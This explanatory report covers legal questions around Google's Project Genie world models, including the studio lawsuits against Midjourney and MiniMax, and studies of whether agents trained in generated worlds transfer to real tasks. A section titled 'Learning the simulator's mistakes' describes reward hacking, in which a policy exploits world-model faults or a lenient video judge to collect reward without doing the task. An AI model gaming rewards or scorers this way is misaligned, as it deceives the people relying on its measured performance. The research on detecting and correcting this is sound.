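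Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* compares AI generators with the Betamax, a video recorder that Sony introduced in 1975. Disney and Universal sued Sony because customers were recording films from television. The Supreme Court sided with Sony in 1984, partly because the machine had substantial lawful uses, as Project Genie does. But Betamax owners recorded broadcasters' programmes on machines at home, and Sony had no part in it after the sale. Google's model draws Link on Google's chips and may add details the user never mentioned. The studios' argument for direct infringement therefore seems stronger against Google than it would have been against Sony.

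A company can also be liable when its users infringe copyright. Contributory infringement generally means knowingly helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. Vicarious infringement means profiting from infringement that the company had the right and ability to stop.

In March 2026, the Supreme Court limited this kind of liability for internet providers in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. OpenAI soon used the decision successfully in its own litigation, and Midjourney filed a similar motion in July, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). Midjourney says there is no evidence that it encouraged users to produce protected material, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

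Google could make that argument more easily than MiniMax. The studios alleged that MiniMax had advertised Hailuo AI with pictures of their superheroes, and the judge let a claim of encouraging infringement proceed on that basis. Google's launch examples were scenes like a cat on a robot vacuum cleaner. In May it did suggest a "comic book hero" as a character, but that is much less specific than advertising with Spider-Man.

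A vicarious infringement claim might be harder for Google to defend against. By blocking Donald Duck, Google has shown that it can at least partly control which characters appear. The studios would also have to show that Google profits from the infringement, which could be difficult because Genie is one of many products in a $200-a-month subscription, and few people are likely to subscribe just for one-minute sessions in an imitation of Hyrule.

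### Where the studios' lawsuits stand

No court has yet given a final ruling on these questions in the studios' cases against Midjourney and MiniMax. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The court has since combined the two cases.

It also sent the parties to a private mediator, with a deadline of August 19, 2026, according to a case summary by the law firm McKool Smith. That month, the studios opposed Midjourney's July motion, arguing that the *Cox* decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported. They added that the motion did not address their vicarious claim, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-October. If Midjourney wins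 the motion, the contributory claim will be removed, but the studios can still argue that Midjourney does the copying itself.

Midjourney has also asked how the studios use AI. *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* (Atkins, 2026) reported that in June a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some of this information but rejected Midjourney's broader requests.

The studios got much more in return. On September 29, the magistrate judge approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give them a complete copy of the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reported that the copy must include captions, and that a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out. The studios' experts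 will be able to search for their own films and see how the captions describe them. If many captions say "Elsa", Midjourney will find it harder to argue that its model learned her appearance by accident. Nobody outside Google can do this for Genie, because Google has not released the training data and has described it only in general terms.

The MiniMax case is at an earlier stage. The judge refused to dismiss it after finding that sample pictures made by the studios' lawyers plausibly showed that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The studios still have to prove their allegations.

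Neither case involves a world that a user can walk around in. Google might argue that a player who steers a character for a minute contributes more to the result than someone who types a prompt for a picture. This defence seems weak, because the model still draws Link even if the player decides where he goes.

### What the November gallery changed

Users were publishing imitation games long before Google added a community gallery to Project Genie in November 2026. They posted recordings on social media in January, and Google had an earlier public gallery of users' worlds.

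Publication matters legally because US copyright owners control several different uses of their work. A user who makes a Mario world and shows it to nobody may already have infringed Nintendo's rights to copy and adapt its character. Putting the world in a public gallery may also infringe Nintendo's rights to distribute and publicly display the character, and it makes the company much more likely to find out.

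Google's position is less clear. US law protects websites from some claims over material that users upload if the sites meet certain conditions, including removing infringing material when the owner complains. YouTube relies on this protection. But the law was written for sites that store what users upload, and in Project Genie, Google's models generate the images. A court might decide that the protection doesn't cover a character that Google generated and displayed in its own gallery.

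Remixing also makes removal harder. If 50 people remix a Mario world and Google takes down the original, the 50 new versions may still contain Mario. Google would need to trace every remix or check each one separately. A remix may also need its own check even if the original passed, because the model generates the world again and could draw a closer likeness. But Google has more time to check a gallery world than a live session, because it could examine a whole recording before publishing without making any player wait for the next frame. Google does not appear to have said whether it does this.

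## Do agents learn anything useful in generated worlds?

Agents have learned useful things in generated worlds, but the best evidence comes from learned world models other than Genie. Robots that practised inside them later did better at real tasks. In Genie 3, a Google DeepMind agent got better at finding its way around, but the researchers measured the improvement only in other Genie 3 worlds. Google DeepMind's stepping-stone argument depends on transfer, meaning how far skills learned in a simulation carry over to another environment or to the real world.

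It also matters whether researchers used the world model to train an agent, which changes its behavior, or only to test how well it already performs. Some of the best-known examples do neither and just show that an agent can move around in a generated world.

### SIMA in Genie 3 worlds

SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual worlds, looks at the screen and presses keys as a human player would. In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter put a recent version into Genie 3 worlds and gave it goals, which it pursued by sending movement commands to Genie. This was a demonstration to see whether such worlds would be suitable for training agents later. They warned that agents could perform only a limited range of actions directly.

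In December 2025, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) introduced a Gemini model of the same name. The team trained it in seven commercial games and three research environments, first on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. The trained model roughly doubled the original SIMA's success rate in those environments and came close to the human players. Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite, the model the team started from, completed only 3.2% of the tasks, and the more capable Gemini Pro completed 7%. This supports Google DeepMind's premise that agents need practice, though the practice took place in conventional games rather than generated worlds.

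SIMA 2 also did fairly well in games the team had left out of its training. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the original SIMA. The tasks were hard for beginners; people who had never played Minecraft succeeded at about 19% of a sample of them on their first attempt.

The team then put SIMA 2 into photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, where it could navigate to particular places and objects. They reported examples rather than a success rate, so this was closer to a demonstration than a test.

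Google DeepMind trained SIMA 2 in Genie 3 in a separate experiment. SIMA 2 attempted tasks in urban worlds, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. A Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100 based on a video, with 50 or more counting as success. DeepMind trained SIMA 2 on these scored attempts, then tested it in natural landscapes, where one task was to walk to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

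This is the clearest published case of an agent learning in Genie. The improvement on natural landscapes shows that SIMA 2 hadn't just memorised a few streets. But Genie 3 generated both sets of worlds, so SIMA 2 could have learned habits that work only in Genie, such as adjusting to how the image responds to a key press.

The scoring is another weakness, because SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what the Gemini judge scores highly. The team had adjusted the judge's instructions to align its scoring with people's preferences on a small set of recordings, which reduces this risk. A gain of 25 points is also hard to interpret, because it turns a failure into a success if the score rises from 30 to 55, but not if it rises from 10 to 35.

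The team got firmer evidence from ASKA, a Viking survival game that they had also left out of the original training. After practising there on tasks set and scored by Gemini, SIMA 2 got much further through the game's fixed building sequence and built a shelter within an hour. Because ASKA is a conventional game, whether the shelter was built doesn't depend on a judge's assessment of the video.

The self-improvement method therefore seems to work, but it is less clear how much Genie adds, because the team did not compare practice in Genie's worlds with the same amount of practice in ordinary games. They reasonably called the Genie result a "preliminary" example. They also acknowledged that SIMA 2 has a short memory and struggles with long tasks, so it would need more than extra worlds to become a general agent.

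### Elephants and tornadoes on the road

On February 6, 2026, eight days after Project Genie opened, Waymo (2026) announced a world model it had built on Genie 3. Waymo, like Google, belongs to Alphabet. Its robotaxis use cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so ordinary Genie video would give its driving software only part of the input it needs. Waymo trained the model further to generate both camera and lidar data.

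Waymo's examples include a tornado, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can also rearrange a road, change its traffic lights, or replay a real drive with a different decision, for example to check whether a car that gave way could safely have kept going. Methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings have trouble when the new route takes the car somewhere its cameras didn't see.

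The case for simulating rare events is strong. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. If something happens once in a billion miles, there was only about an 18% chance that they had encountered it. Waiting for enough real examples could take decades, and some of them would be dangerous.

The rarer an event is, the harder it is to check the simulation. Waymo can compare a generated traffic jam with thousands of real ones, but it probably has no recording of an elephant stepping in front of one of its cars. If the generated elephant moves too slowly, the driving software could pass the test and still misjudge a real one. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, and says this gives the most realistic results because they start from real footage. That would help with snowstorms and floods, which other drivers have filmed.

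It is not entirely clear whether Waymo uses the model for training, testing or both. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that Waymo's technology trains on the unusual situations. Waymo wrote about preparing its driving software for them and about creating "a more rigorous safety benchmark", which is a kind of test. The announcement is good evidence that a company with real cars finds Genie worth adapting, but it gives no figure for how much the model has improved Waymo's driving.

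### A simulated humanoid plays checkers

Google DeepMind's robotics experiment with Genie 4 showed a simulated humanoid playing checkers, with Gemini 4 Argon supplying the plan as text captions. *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* (喻, 2026) identifies the robot as Apollo, made by the American company Apptronik. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, told reporters to expect more "hybrid world models" of this kind, in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a simulation.

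Google DeepMind says the method "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations", but it presented only a demonstration. It did not report that a real Apollo robot had learned anything from the simulation, or that anyone had compared the simulated game with a real one.

The design also limits what a robot could learn from it. A caption such as "Apollo picks up the piece" doesn't specify how far each finger should move. If Genie 4 follows the caption, it will show Apollo picking up the piece even if a real hand would have dropped it. This could help people or a planning model visualise a task, but a robot that needs to improve its grip has to see what happens when its own movements are slightly wrong.

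When Google wanted a real robot to learn a skill, it used a conventional physics simulator instead of a generated world. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), published two weeks before the Genie 4 preview, describes how Argon controls Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to throw soda cans into a pedal bin. Argon built a copy of the bin for practice in MuJoCo, a simulator with programmed rules. The post also lists steering video world models as a use of Argon, so Google is pursuing both approaches.

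Parker-Holder told heise online that researchers still have to make robots grasp any object and walk on any surface reliably. After that, robots will have to understand unpredictable human behaviour, and he thinks world models could help most with this. It would be hard to program a simulator with everything people might do in a kitchen. But Genie 4 still has trouble with several independent agents, so it is weak in the area where he expects world models to help most.

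### Robots that practised in a learned world

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from New York University and the University of California, Berkeley, provides the best measurement of transfer. It trained a robot arm's policy, the model that chooses its actions, inside a video world model and then tested it on real robots. The world model was much more specialised than Genie. It had learned from recordings of robots and predicted what the camera would see after each movement of the arm.

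They started with a policy that had learned by imitating human demonstrations. For each task, the policy made eight attempts in the world model, each up to 40 steps long. OpenAI's GPT-4o watched the generated videos and marked each attempt as a success or failure. The attempts then received a score,

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *r* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *μ* is the average for the group, and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the results vary. If two attempts out of eight succeed, those two get a score of about 1.6 and the other six get about −0.5. Training makes the movements in high-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the researchers discard the group.

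They compared the result with three alternatives: the original policy, one that imitated successful attempts from the world model without reinforcement learning, and one that practised by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator designed to copy the same robot and tasks. The table gives the success rates on real robots.

| Task | Imitation only | Imitation, including generated successes | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
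|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

Practice in the world model gave an average success rate of 67.5% across the four tasks, compared with 45% for SIMPLER and 28.5% for the original policy. Sharma and colleagues also report an 18-fold improvement on the blue sink, from 4% to 72%. That ratio is imprecise because 4% of 50 attempts is only two successes. The rise of 68 percentage points is a better summary, and it is far too large to be luck.

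The policy trained in SIMPLER had practised copies of the exact test tasks, while the policy trained in the world model had practised other tasks. But the researchers had to give partial credit in SIMPLER, because the original policy rarely finished a task there and would otherwise have had almost no successes to learn from. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the scoring rather than the simulator.

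Sharma and colleagues also tested the idea that more variety produces better agents, which is central to Google DeepMind's argument. Adding four tasks with new instructions raised the success rate from 74% to 81%, and adding five tasks from a larger dataset had the same effect. Adding distracting objects to the starting pictures raised it to 78%. They measured these gains inside the world model, so it isn't known how much of the improvement would carry over to a real robot.

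Practice on one task can also make an agent worse at others, which is a problem if the goal is a more general agent. When the policy practised from a picture of the actual test drawer, its success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but its performance on other tasks generally fell.

*WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for world models, found a similar result with smaller numbers. It trained policies inside two learned world models, WoVR and Ctrl-World, and tested them on a real robot that had to lift a bottle. The policies made 25% and 30% progress through the stages of the task, compared with 10% for a policy that had only imitated demonstrations. The improvement is real, but a robot at this level isn't very useful yet.

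The benchmark also compared practice in learned worlds with practice in a conventional simulator, using that simulator for the final test. Practice in a learned world always beat imitation alone, but practice in the simulator worked better still. This is unsurprising, because the simulator matched the test exactly and so had no errors for agents to learn. The result suggests that learned worlds are most useful where nobody can build an accurate simulator, such as for a cluttered kitchen.

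### Ranking robots in a video model

Researchers can also use a world model to decide which version of a robot's software, or policy, is best, without training the robot in it. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) did this with Google's video generator Veo, which they had trained further on robot recordings. They ran eight policies for a two-armed robot through five kinds of task, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. People watched the generated videos and judged whether each attempt succeeded. The team then checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

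The model ranked the eight policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It would therefore be useful for choosing between two policies but misleading for deciding whether one was reliable enough to sell.

The team also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. To measure ranking mistakes, they took each condition, found the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition the model had ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and averaged these differences. The result was 0.06, or six percentage points, so the model mostly misordered conditions with similar real success rates.

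The most practical result may be about safety. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. Such tests can be valuable even if the model gets many details wrong, because engineers can confirm each suspected problem before acting on it.

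Each simulated attempt lasted only eight seconds, and the team said it had yet to solve consistent simulation over a minute or more. Small objects and contact also caused problems. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Genie can run for much longer, but nobody has published a comparable check of its predictions against 1,600 real trials.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

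An agent that practises in a faulty world can learn to exploit its faults. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a case in which a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, was supposed to learn to pick up a box. In the world model, the policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the box teleport into its grasp, so the policy got its reward without learning to grasp anything.

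This problem is worse for agents trained with reinforcement learning than for human players. A Project Genie user who sees a fence disappear will probably just be annoyed. An agent learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, so if a fault helps it even once in a thousand attempts, training can teach it to exploit that fault regularly.

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University gave the problem a precise definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Suppose *J* is the average reward that a policy earns. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, *A* and *B*, for which

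*J*(*A*) > *J*(*B*) in reality, but *J*(*B*) > *J*(*A*) in the model.

For example, a careful grasp might lift the box 60% of the time in reality, while the teleporting pose never lifts it. If the model predicts 70% for the careful grasp and 95% for the pose, training will favour the pose. If the model were wrong about both by the same amount, the agent would still learn the careful grasp.

The researchers proved that a large enough range of policies always contains such a pair, unless the model ranks all the policies in their true order or rates them all equally. Limiting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. But the proof doesn't show that training will find such a pair, or that the agent will do much worse if it does. Sharma and colleagues' robot improved even though its world model was imperfect.

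One of the paper's more useful results is a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan without exploitation, under a looser definition of the term. Longer attempts leave more chances for errors, such as the fence vanishing from the meadow. A 1% risk of an important mistake at each step would affect about 10% of ten-step attempts and 33% of 40-step ones. Short tasks are therefore safer to practise than long ones, which counts against the idea that agents could learn to run a household in generated worlds.

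Better-looking video won't necessarily solve this. *WoVR+* (2026) tests the quality of a model's video separately from the model's usefulness for improving a policy. A scene can look perfect until a robot does something absent from the training footage. *WorldSample* (2026) similarly warns that when a policy relies heavily on imagined attempts, false images and wrong responses to actions can make the generated world diverge from the real one.

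### Correcting the model

The G1's researchers fixed the problem by recording the real robot as it tried the trick and failed to move the box, then using the recordings to correct the world model. Sharma and colleagues made a similar correction with about 100 real attempts at each of four tasks. After more practice in the updated model, the arm's success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 95%.

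This reply weakens the claim that simulation can replace real experience, but simulation still greatly reduces how much real experience is needed. At 30 seconds each, 400 real attempts would take less than three and a half hours. The correction works best when researchers can safely let the robot fail, and Waymo could not collect data on bad reactions to elephants this way.

Researchers can also train the model on more failures. A model that has mostly seen successful demonstrations may show a robot succeeding whatever it does, which would prevent an agent from learning from near misses. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) gave its world model incorrect arm movements and found that it usually generated the resulting failures, including near misses.

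The model that scores the videos needs checking too. Sharma and colleagues warn that it can score a failed attempt as a success, and that an agent could exploit this even if the generated world were perfect. They recommend rigorous safety checks before anyone uses an agent trained this way where mistakes could be dangerous.

Using the world model only for testing avoids much of the problem, because the agent can't adapt to the model's errors. But if engineers tried 10,000 versions of a policy in the model and kept the one with the best score, they might still select a version that happened to benefit from a fault. This is much less of a worry with eight policies and real trials afterwards, as in the Veo experiment.

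### Have Project Genie's users helped?

No published result appears to show that Project Genie's users or their worlds improved an agent. The SIMA Team ran its Genie 3 experiment in worlds the researchers had generated themselves, and published it the month before the app opened. Waymo credits Genie's original training on video and Waymo's own additional training. Google DeepMind still lists the training of agents like SIMA as one of Genie 4's future applications.

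Users could still be useful, because they may ask for worlds that a robotics researcher wouldn't think of. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that a wider range of tasks can help, though an agent won't necessarily learn anything it needs from a strange world. Google could test this by training one copy of SIMA in worlds made from users' prompts and another in the same number of worlds made from researchers' prompts, then giving both the same unfamiliar tasks outside Genie.
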